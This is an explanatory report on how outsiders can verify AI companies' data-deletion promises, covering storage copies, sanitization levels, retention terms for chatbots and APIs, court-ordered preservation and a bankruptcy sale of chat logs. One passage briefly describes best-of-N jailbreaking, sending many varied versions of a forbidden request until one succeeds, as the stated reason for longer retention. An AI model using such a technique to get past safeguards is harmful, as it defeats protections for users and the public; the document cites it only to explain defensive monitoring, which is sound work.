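# How to verify that AI companies delete what they promise to delete

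## What deletion means and why it is hard to prove

AI companies hold large amounts of data that they have reason, or a duty, to destroy. A chatbot provider keeps its users' conversations, and a model developer keeps the text, images and code it trained on, along with saved copies of its models. Companies promise in privacy policies and customer contracts, and sometimes under court order, to destroy specific data or files by a specific time. Such a promise is a deletion commitment. The retention period is how long a company says it keeps a kind of data before deleting it.

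Outsiders can rarely inspect the systems these promises cover. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It found that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information. One of its sample claims is close to a deletion commitment: "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". Promises to delete are vague because "deleted" can refer to at least six different operations and because the data are seldom stored in one place.

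### Where one message goes

When a user types a question about a medical test into a chatbot, the company's software writes the message to a live database so that the conversation is there when the user comes back. For a large service, that database runs on many machines. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database that OpenAI runs behind ChatGPT, with a primary server that takes all the writes, a standby that continuously mirrors it, and nearly 50 read-only replicas in several regions. A cache, which holds recently used data in fast memory, serves most of the reads. The database software also copies a whole row whenever a program changes one field in it, and the old version stays until a cleaning process removes it. Zhang does not specify whether message text is stored in this database or in the other systems to which OpenAI has moved heavier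 workloads, but replicas, caches and stale versions are ordinary features of any service of that size.

If users can search their old conversations, a search index holds another copy of the text. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) found six places where Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, could hold a record: the index itself, caches, a log of recent changes, event logs, backup snapshots and replicas on other servers. Elasticsearch had a command for deleting a chosen record from the index, but it did not guarantee when the record would be removed, and the other five places had no such command. The researchers wrote about 450 lines of code that cleaned the places one by one. Running it took about 24 minutes on a 33-gigabyte collection, and most of that time went to restoring a backup, deleting the record and making a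 new backup. Thorough deletion was therefore feasible and took fairly little effort once the researchers knew where the copies were.

Other copies leave the product. If an automated filter flags the message, a copy may go to a queue for safety reviewers, who add notes. Records of use flow to an analytics platform, where staff study how people use the product. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's platform held over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets in January 2026. By May it held 1.5 exabytes in 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), which draws on an interview with the head of the platform. Neither account gives the share that comes from conversations. One employee complained to Xu and colleagues that "we have a lot of tables that are fairly similar" and that it took "tons of time" to work out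 which to use. OpenAI also had to keep tables synchronized across two clouds while it moved 600 petabytes to a second provider. However, tracing where a record went should be easier because code in a single repository produces every table on the platform and each table has a named owner.

Suppliers also hold copies, including the cloud host and any contractor who labels or reviews data. In a case that Sun and colleagues describe, the Danish regulator criticised a municipality for using an outside processor that offered no way to delete data on demand.

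Finally, if its terms allow, the company may clean the message and mix it with many others in a training set, where it can be hard to find again. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, could not find all the pictures of a person who asked for deletion because it had not tagged the billions of photographs it gathered from the internet.

Training can leave a trace of the message in a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, of which there are often many billions. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, in response to the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and a developer may save many in one run. Any influence the message had is spread across the weights in a checkpoint rather than stored in a row of its own, although a model can memorise some passages well enough to repeat them. *ExD* (2023), a paper on explaining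 deletion, lists making a model forget what it has memorised among the unsolved difficulties.

| Where a copy sits | What deletion there would consist of | What can easily survive |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | Removing the row from the primary server and every replica | Old versions of the row |
| Cache | Evicting the entry, or emptying the whole cache | The entry, until it expires |
| Search index and logs | Rewriting the index without the message and editing the log files | Entries that the software has only marked as dead |
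| Safety-review queue | Removing the case, the attached message and the reviewers' notes | Extracts in other case files |
| Analytics platform | Finding every table with the message, or with data derived from it, and rewriting each one | Derived tables that no longer carry the user's name |
| Backups | Waiting for the backup to expire, rewriting it, or destroying its encryption key | The whole message, until then |
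| Suppliers | Passing on the request, after which each supplier repeats the steps above | The supplier's own backups |
| Training set | Finding the cleaned text and rebuilding the files without it | Earlier versions of the dataset |
| Model weights | Destroying every checkpoint that training on the message affected, or retraining without it | Other models built from those checkpoints |

### What "deleted" can mean

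When a user presses "delete", the product usually starts by hiding the message. The software marks the record and stops displaying it, but the record stays where it was. This lets people recover things they deleted by mistake. Google Cloud (2024) calls this stage soft deletion and allows up to 30 days for recovery.

Closing an account stops a person from logging in, but it doesn't necessarily delete anything they wrote. Some organisations treat closure and deletion as the same, like the French retailer Brico Privé, which paid a €500,000 fine for deactivating accounts on request while keeping the data.

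A storage system keeps a list of pointers to where each piece of data is on the disk. The quickest way to delete something is to remove its pointer and mark the space as free, but the bytes remain until the system writes something else there. Most Google Cloud products work this way, and the company says that clearing data from its active systems generally takes about two months, enough for two major rounds of cleaning. Backups run on their own cycle, so complete deletion can take up to about six months.

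Overwriting replaces the bytes themselves, and how well it works depends on the device. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the reference text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so the claim "we wiped it" is incomplete without a stated level of effort. The July 2025 draft sets out three levels of sanitization. "Clear" protects against someone who uses the device's normal interface, "purge" protects against a state-of-the-art laboratory, and "destroy" does the same as purge and also leaves the device unable to store data. Even a factory reset that only removes pointers to the data can count as "clear" if the user's interface offers no way to get the data back. Overwriting is less reliable on flash drives because old data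 may remain in storage that the user cannot address. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage shows its user only 900.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by encrypting data before storing them, then destroying every copy of the key when the data must be deleted. The encrypted data stay in place but can no longer be read. This method, called cryptographic erasure, also works on backups that are not due to be deleted for months. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote in the draft that it may be the only viable option for cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical disks. It does not affect copies that someone made in readable form.

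The last resort is to destroy the medium by shredding, melting or burning it. But the draft advises against shredding and pulverising storage devices for all but the least sensitive data, because even small fragments of modern devices hold so much information.

All of these operations act on a copy that somebody has already found, but finding every copy is most of the problem when a company promises to delete data. The NIST draft assumes that organisations can correctly identify where their information is, and leaves that "critical initial step" out of scope. *IoT Expunge* (2020), which proposes a way to verify deletion from a storage device, also leaves this step out. It splits the task into tracking down every replica and making the stored data unrecoverable, then assumes a single device and calls the tracking "a significant independent problem in itself".

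### Why no answer proves that the last copy is gone

Cryptographers call the party that says it has deleted something the "prover" and the party that checks the claim the "verifier".

A prover can show quite easily that it *has* a file. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file of any length. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the hash begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. So a verifier who also has the file can pick a fresh random number and ask the prover for the hash of that number followed by the file. Only someone with access to the file can answer. More refined versions, called proofs of retrievability, let the verifier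 check without keeping the whole file.

A company can show that it destroyed one known copy of a file, but nothing it says can show that no other copy exists. This is called the completeness problem. Suppose two companies hold the same file and promise to delete it. The first does so. The second copies the file to a drive the verifier doesn't know about, then does everything the first company does. It can answer every question as though that drive did not exist, so it passes any test that the honest company passes.

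Specialists agree that deletion is hard to prove. In *Proving Erasure*, Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) say this is because ordinary information can be copied without detection. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) applies this to certificates of deletion, which are signed statements that data were destroyed, and concludes that a certificate can at most convince its reader that one copy is gone.

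The one known exception requires quantum physics. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) showed that a user can encode an encrypted message in quantum states, which cannot in general be copied and which measurement disturbs. To produce a valid deletion certificate, the holder must measure the states in a way that makes the message unrecoverable, even for someone who later gets the key. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) removed one practical obstacle by letting a user with an ordinary computer upload and check such data. The server must still be a quantum machine, and a company that has read a message in plain text can copy that text. The method cannot prove deletion of the conversations and checkpoints now stored on ordinary disks.

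The impossibility holds only when the prover has storage that the verifier cannot see or limit. A verifier who can inspect the building, control the keys or limit the available memory is in a better position, but each of these adds an assumption that somebody has to defend. Deletion commitments are still falsifiable, in the sense that Brundage and colleagues require, because one surviving copy refutes the claim. Searches that find no copies can only make the claim more likely, by an amount that depends on how likely they were to find a copy if one existed.

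Hashes also let a company specify which file it promises to delete. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint, usually a hash, that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. For example, a developer could publish the hash of a checkpoint in March and promise to destroy the checkpoint in June. Just before the deletion, an inspector would compute the file's hash. If it matches the published one, the developer has not swapped in a worthless file. If the content is short or guessable, the company should add a long random string before hashing, or outsiders could hash likely messages until one matches. The commitment covers only exact copies, because changing the last decimal place of one weight produces an entirely different hash even though the model behaves as before.

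### Error, neglect and concealment

Data can outlive a deletion commitment for three reasons, and a check that works well for one may be useless for another.

The first kind of failure is error, where the company built a deletion process that didn't work. Google warns its users that outages, bugs or failures in its protocols may delay deletion. The European enforcement decisions that Sun and colleagues studied include cases where software silently dropped requests or someone had set the wrong expiry date. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) works through simple scenarios in which even genuine attempts at deletion go wrong. Because the company also wants the data deleted, its own logs are useful evidence, and comparing a sample of deletion requests with what remains in storage will find many faults.

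Neglect means that nobody built a deletion process, or that the process does not cover every copy. The same decisions cover companies whose new software could not delete older data, and a telecoms firm that kept sending marketing emails to an address it had agreed to erase. The company's logs are a poor guide in such cases, because a system that everyone forgot is missing from the logs too. Goldsteen, Douek and colleagues (2019), in *Forgotten @ Scale*, list tracking every location of a person's data as the first requirement for deletion in a large organisation. A verifier who suspects neglect has to find those locations independently instead of relying on the company's account.

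Concealment means deliberately keeping a copy while claiming to have deleted it. Even a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fit on a hand-sized drive. The suspected company supplies the logs, interviews and guided tours, so the verifier needs evidence that the company cannot select or forge.

The three can look identical from outside. In 17 of the decisions, organisations that had done nothing told people that their data were gone. Sun and colleagues think the cause was probably incompetence or ignorance, but a company that meant to deceive would have sent the same reply.

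## Turning an AI company's deletion commitments into testable claims

A verifier first has to establish what a company promised. Companies spread their terms over several web pages, usually one for each product. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers conversations with the chatbot, while its developer documentation sets out separate terms for the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate pages for individuals (*How long do you store my data?*), businesses (*How long do you store my organization's data?*) and its most capable models (*Covered Models*). Google (2025) described the terms for its Gemini chatbot, and Google has others for Gemini in Workspace, its office software for organisations.

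### What companies promise about conversations

| Product | Company and date of terms | Ordinary rule | What the company may keep for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | OpenAI, November 2026 | Hides a deleted chat at once and schedules it for deletion within 30 days | Chats it has already de-identified; chats it must keep for security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | OpenAI, November 2026 | May keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | Chats that the user decides to save |
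| OpenAI API | OpenAI, November 2026 | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Logs that the law requires, or that it needs to protect its services or other people |
| Claude for individuals | Anthropic, undated | Hides a deleted chat at once and deletes it from back-end storage within 30 days | Flagged chats (2 years), their safety scores (7 years), feedback (5 years), de-identified training data (5 years) |
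| Claude API | Anthropic, undated | Deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them | Flagged content, scores and feedback, for the same periods as above |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | Anthropic, November 2026 | Keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them | Content in a safety investigation, or that the law requires |
| Gemini for individuals | Google, March 2025 | Keeps chats for up to 72 hours when the user has turned activity saving off | Chats that human reviewers have read (3 years) |
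| Gemini in Workspace | Google, undated | Keeps chats for the period the administrator sets, or 72 hours with history off | All chats, if the administrator chooses to keep them indefinitely |

Most of these rows list 30 days, but the count starts at different moments. For a saved chat in ChatGPT or Claude, it starts when the user deletes the chat, so an undeleted chat can stay for years. For the Claude API, it starts when the prompt arrives, whether or not anyone asks for deletion.

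Anthropic's ordinary deletion rule has an exception for chats flagged by an automated filter. The company may keep these chats for two years and the filter's scores for seven. An older page, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, listed 90 days for business prompts that might break its rules, so the retention period has grown about eightfold. Anthropic doesn't promise on either of its current retention pages to tell users that a filter has flagged their chat, so a user who deletes a conversation can't tell whether the deadline is 30 days or two years.

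Human review creates another long-lived copy. Under the March 2025 terms, Google kept reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them, because it stored them separately from the user's account. Google updated its Gemini privacy page in August 2026 (Google, 2026), so the three-year figure needs checking against the newer version.

OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt "de-identified" data, meaning data stripped of the details that connect it to a person, from their deletion commitments. De-identification gives the user some protection, although a long message about a rare illness may identify its author even without a name. It also makes deletion harder to check. Once a company has cut the link between a chat and an account, it may be unable to find that chat when the user asks for its deletion, and an auditor who searches by account will not find it either.

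If users let Anthropic train on their chats, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but Anthropic states that the chat's data stay in training runs already under way and in models it has already trained.

Sometimes a company's pages are inconsistent. Anthropic tells API customers that it deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of December 2026, describes the same kind of content as "not retained by default", with an exception for its most capable models. Perhaps the first statement covers everything, including safety logs, and the second covers what individual features store. A verifier should ask the company to confirm in writing which statement governs, because a prompt found on a server after ten days would breach the second but not the first.

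### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a contract term under which a provider says it does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which customers qualify. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, describes it as one name for several promises, each with its own conditions. This is more accurate than OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which calls it "a clear promise".

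Many features fall outside it. OpenAI lists 28 endpoints (the addresses to which a customer's software sends different kinds of request), and 15 are ineligible. These include the endpoints for stored files, saved conversations, large batches of requests and fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on the customer's own data. Most of these features can't work without storing something. Anthropic keeps batch-processing data for 29 days, and its code-execution containers can hold data for up to 30 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the customer.

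A programmer can therefore accidentally use a feature that the agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic warns customers with zero data retention "don't rely on the API to block the feature" when a feature is ineligible. It does block most ineligible features for customers under its US health data arrangement, returning an error message instead of an answer, so blocking is evidently feasible. A customer without blocking should search its own request logs for ineligible features before accusing the provider.

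"Zero" retention also allows short-lived copies. Anthropic promises not to store content "at rest", meaning on a disk or similar medium, after returning the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both use prompt caching, which saves the model's intermediate calculations for a passage for reuse when the same passage appears again. Anthropic holds these calculations in memory until the cache expires, while OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, on storage attached to the processor for up to 24 hours. If a customer asks OpenAI to answer in the background, it also stores the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.

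The companies count all of this as compatible with zero data retention. Yet Anthropic classes another feature, message threads, as ineligible, even though it never writes threads to disk and deletes them within an hour of their last use. The reason may be that a thread contains the conversation itself, while a cache contains numbers computed from it. A test that looks for data on the provider's machines one hour after a request could therefore find some even if the provider has kept its commitment.

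Flagged content is an exception here too. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety filters in any case. OpenAI has a narrower exception for images that a filter marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps because the law requires it to report them. But OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. It can then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff may not normally read. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep the content its filters flag and have people review it.

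Customers can check whether the term is switched on. Anthropic points them to a privacy setting that shows their account's retention period. Checking it catches one common failure, in which a company's new organisation lacks the term because Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. The setting doesn't show what is on the servers.

### Retention for the most capable models

Anthropic narrowed the term "zero data retention" in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs on every platform, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. Individual users saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their chats.

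Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each version separately and then discards it can miss the pattern. Anthropic limited access to the stored data to a small group of approved reviewers, whose tools prevent copying and record each access in a log the reviewers can't alter.

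Many customers objected. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who works closely with Anthropic as saying that companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

OpenAI responded on August 19, 2026 by restating that eligible API customers could have zero data retention on its frontier models. The announcement also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search for patterns across conversations that stay in storage the customer controls. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of the problem but none of the text. Convective gives September 22 as the start of the rollout.

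Anthropic announced a similar design in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic and send any warnings to the customer's security team. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention. The system entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

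Both designs still store conversations, but in the customer's storage instead of the provider's. In Anthropic's tables of eligible features, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. The provider promises to keep no copy once the data have reached the customer's storage, and the customer becomes responsible for deleting the data there, so a verifier has two commitments to check instead of one.

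The customer's part is fairly easy to check because the customer can inspect the storage account, the keys and the access logs. The provider's part is much harder to check. Its systems have to read each conversation in plain text to answer it, and the automated monitor has to read it again later. Either could write a copy somewhere else, and the customer's logs would show only an authorised read. The customer also needs to know who runs the monitor. Pogorelec reports that Amazon and Google operate the safeguards when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, so those customers have to question the cloud company.

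Anthropic has also changed its wording for customers who stay on the standard terms. In June it said it deleted the data after 30 days, except in rare cases where they were part of a safety investigation. On the equivalent page, it later changed the exception to data flagged by its automated systems. This is potentially much wider, since a filter can flag a chat without anyone opening an investigation. *Covered Models* still refers to an investigation, but it describes 30 days as a minimum. Read literally, automatic deletion after "at least 30 days" has no deadline.

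When a company publishes a deletion promise, verifiers should save a dated copy of each page that states it and record the copy's hash. Otherwise, they may test the company's past conduct against terms it adopted later.

### Books, weights and dangerous findings

Companies also promise to delete files that no user can delete. One such promise came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In the $1.5 billion settlement reached in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the downloaded files and the copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve them.

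The Library Genesis files are more clearly defined than "your data". Library Genesis catalogues its files by their hashes, so an inspector with access to Anthropic's storage could search for exact matches. This would miss text that Anthropic had extracted from a book and cleaned for training. To find those copies, the inspector would need to search for passages from the books or have records of how Anthropic processed the files. The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy models that it trained on the books.

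OpenAI's book datasets illustrate the problem with not specifying evidence in advance. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, partly on two collections called Books1 and Books2. When authors later sued, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had deleted both in mid-2022 because it no longer used them. Because nobody demanded an explanation until after the deletion, the authors' lawyers had to seek internal messages about why it happened. A record made at the time, with the files' hashes and the names of those who approved the deletion, would at least have established which files OpenAI deleted and on whose authority.

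Firm public commitments to delete checkpoints are rare. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, Anthropic would delete a model's weights if the model became too dangerous for the company's level of security and interim measures were not enough. Anthropic would judge whether these conditions had been met, and the policy gave outsiders no way to confirm the deletion. The company has since promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases publicly, so a verifier can't assume that old weights are due for deletion.

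Companies may restrict access to dangerous information instead of deleting it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to details of cryptographic weaknesses they had found. That may well be the better choice, since people who have to repair a weakness need to know what it is. But it is a different promise and needs a different test. A claim of restricted access is false only if an unauthorized person can open the file, so finding a copy does not refute it. Testing the claim requires a list of who has access, a log of who used it, and an attempt by an outsider to get in. The company can also lift the restriction at any time.

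Some companies also restrict access to ordinary customer data instead of deleting it sooner. OpenAI's arrangement for keeping encrypted logs that staff may not normally read, formerly called "Eyes Off", limits who sees the content but doesn't reduce how long it is kept. Anthropic says its health-data arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs "rather than requiring immediate deletion". A customer who reads either arrangement as a promise to delete will test whether the data is gone instead of who can access it.

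### Splitting a promise into six parts

A verifier can turn any of these promises into testable claims by answering six questions about it:

1. Object: which data or files does the promise cover, and does it include extracts, scores and other records made from them?
2. Locations: which systems must be clear, and do they include backups and suppliers?
3. Trigger: what event starts the clock, and who can observe it?
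4. Deadline: on what date is the company in breach if the data still exist?
5. Exceptions: who decides that one applies, how long can it last, and does anyone tell the person affected?
6. Evidence owed: what must the company show, to whom, and when?

For each answer, the verifier then writes down an observation that would prove the company broke that part of the promise. If nobody could make that observation, even with full access to the company's systems, that part is too vague to test. If only an insider could make it, that part is testable, but an outsider will need an audit or some other form of access.

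When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI "schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days", according to its current terms. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and chats it must keep longer because of security or legal obligations. If a user deletes a chat on March 1, the 30 days end on March 31.

The trigger is the clearest part of OpenAI's deletion commitment. The user presses a button and can record the time, and OpenAI should have a matching log entry. The terms also make clear that archiving a chat does not trigger deletion.

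The object is "it", the saved chat. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI explains that files the user has saved separately from the conversation must be deleted separately. The promise doesn't make clear whether "it" includes records made from the chat, such as a safety filter's score, a reviewer's notes or a row in an analytics table. If an auditor found a paragraph of the chat quoted in a reviewer's notes in May, OpenAI could argue that the notes were never part of the chat.

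"Its systems" is even vaguer, since it may or may not include a supplier's server or a backup. OpenAI allows backups to hold a deleted Library file, which the user saved separately, for up to 30 additional days, but its sentence about chats doesn't mention backups. If the same allowance applied to chats, the last copy would have to be gone by April 30. Otherwise, a backup from early March that still existed on April 1 would be a breach.

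The deadline can be read in two ways. OpenAI may mean that it will finish deleting the chat by March 31, which is the natural reading and the one most users would assume. It may also mean that it will have scheduled the chat for deletion by March 31, in which case the sentence gives no date for the deletion itself. A verifier who reports a breach on April 1 should expect OpenAI to raise the second reading. Anthropic avoids this problem by writing that a deleted conversation is "deleted from our back-end storage systems within 30 days". Even a firm deadline needs some tolerance, because deletion can take time. For business customers who shorten their retention period, Anthropic runs a daily background process that can take several days to remove large amounts of data.

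An outsider cannot test the exceptions. OpenAI does not promise to tell users that it de-identified a chat before they deleted it, or that it is keeping one for security, and it sets no maximum period for keeping either kind. The legal exception can cover many chats at once. In the *New York Times* copyright case, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. Because of these exceptions, finding a chat in OpenAI's storage on April 1 would not by itself prove a breach. Proof would also require OpenAI's record of which exceptions applied to that chat, with a date showing that the record was made before the search.

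Finally, the sentence does not promise any evidence of deletion, and the user gets no certificate, log entry or notice of completion. The user can observe only that the chat has left the screen and that OpenAI's support staff will not restore it, and both would also be true if the company had only hidden the chat. According to OpenAI's terms for business customers, software that requests a deleted Library file may get the error "File not found in workspace" while a backup still holds the file.

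So a user can test only the trigger and whether the chat disappears from view. An auditor inside the company could also test the deadline for the live database, once OpenAI had confirmed which reading it intended. Nobody can test the promise for derived records, suppliers and backups until OpenAI says whether it covers them.

Better drafting could fix most of these faults. A testable version might commit OpenAI to erasing the text of a chat, its attachments and any extracts from its live systems and those of its suppliers within 30 days of a user's deletion request. Backups would expire within a further 30 days. If an exception applied, OpenAI would record the reason and an end date before the first deadline, and would tell the user unless the law forbade it. Twice a year, an outside auditor would choose a random sample of deletion requests, search the listed systems for the chats and publish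 the number found. If the auditor found a chat in the live database in April that the user had deleted in February, with no exception on record, OpenAI would have breached the commitment.

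## Checking what can lawfully override a deletion commitment

An auditor who finds a deleted chat on a company's servers after the deadline has to rule out lawful explanations before alleging a breach. A court may have ordered the company to keep the chat, or a statute may allow the company to refuse to erase it. A bankrupt company may be about to pass the chat to a buyer who never promised to delete anything.

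### The order to keep what ChatGPT users deleted

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI in federal court in New York over its use of their articles to train its models. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and the evidence was in users' conversations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order imposed a legal hold, a duty to preserve data as possible evidence. It applied even to chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and to data that privacy laws required it to erase.

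*New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, reports that Wang was concerned about bias in the evidence. For example, if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall deleted their chats more often than other users, the surviving logs would understate the copying.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the newspaper's request "vastly overbroad" and based on speculation, and argued that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. Wang refused within days but left OpenAI free to ask again. She thought she didn't yet have the facts to judge whether the burden was proportionate. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June.

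The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, and Wang confirmed the Enterprise exclusion at a hearing on May 27. It had no effect on API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs of their prompts and outputs. OpenAI published its explanation for users on June 5, 23 days after the order. Someone who deleted a sensitive chat in mid-May could easily have assumed it would be gone by mid-June.

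OpenAI didn't break its written promise by obeying, because its terms allowed it to keep deleted chats for legal reasons. But for months, a user who relied on the 30-day figure would have been wrong about when their deleted chats would be erased.

On October 9, 2025, Wang approved the parties' agreement to end the general duty as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement released conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company also had to preserve data from accounts the Times had flagged.

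Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it was still storing "limited historical April–September 2025 user data", which only a small legal and security team could access. The data probably start in April because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day deletion window when the order arrived in May.

In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Wang declined to change her order in December, and Stein upheld it in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so most of the people affected had probably never pressed "delete". Handing over the sample also gives the publishers' lawyers and experts copies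 that OpenAI can't delete, so anyone checking whether these conversations have been deleted at the end of the case will need evidence from the recipients too.

### When the law lets a company refuse

People in the European Union can demand erasure of their personal data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 17(3) lets a company keep data it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It also has exceptions for free expression, public health, and archives and research.

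The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state. A New York judge's order does not create such a duty, so OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims to keep a German user's deleted chats. That exception covers only data necessary for the claim, and necessity is hard to show for millions of chats that nobody has read. When OpenAI addressed the GDPR in June 2025, it said only that it was complying with the order because "we must follow the law". The October agreement removed much of this problem by no longer requiring OpenAI to keep the European conversations.

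Article 17(3) does not list monitoring for abuse among its exceptions, so a company that keeps flagged chats for this purpose has to rely on the limits of Article 17(1). The right to erasure arises only in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose, or when the person objects and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue processing them. Preventing fraud or attacks can be a legitimate ground, but the company must weigh it against the person's interests, and a regulator may disagree with the result. California's privacy statute is more favourable to companies here because its exceptions to deletion include security, as long as the use of the data is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

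People in the EU can make a company disclose which exception it is using, because Article 12(4) requires a company that refuses an erasure request to give its reasons within a month. Pressing "delete" in an app may not count as a formal request, so a written request is safer.

Many legal holds never appear in public court records. In the United States, a company generally has to start preserving relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and its lawyers usually keep their instructions to staff confidential. The government can also, without going to a judge, require a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. An outsider who finds no court order therefore can't conclude that no hold exists.

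### The sale of Character.AI

On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, some of which play therapists and doctors. The service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating and sell its assets under court supervision.

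The assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to users registered as minors. Yet the company had written in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this line from the states' objection. Although the promise was about selling data rather than deleting it, a sale can also defeat a deletion commitment by transferring the data to a buyer who never made that commitment.

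The company mainly argued that the same policy permitted the transfer. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause allowing Character.AI to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of company assets. The clause matters because US bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personally identifiable information only if the privacy policy in force on the filing date prohibits transferring it to unaffiliated parties. If it does, a sale that departs from the policy requires a hearing and a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court. The company said the law didn't require an ombudsman because its policy contained no such prohibition. It added that it had too little cash for a much longer process.

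The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It noted that the company had updated the policy on July 1, 2026, while trying to sell its assets, and asked for the earlier versions. But the transfer clause predates that update. The anoni.net community found it in a version dated August 2025, as *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains. California's privacy statute also gives the company some support, because it does not count a transfer in bankruptcy as a "sale" of personal information if the buyer takes control of the business and keeps using the data consistently with the statute.

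The states' strongest argument concerned what would happen after the sale. On November 16 the company signed a contract with the bidder Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the contract, the court would have to approve moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The company's assurances about consent and minors would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy after that. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that they argued the buyer would have no duty to honour users' deletion requests. They also argued that state law prohibited selling users' personal information, especially chats that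 people wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data.

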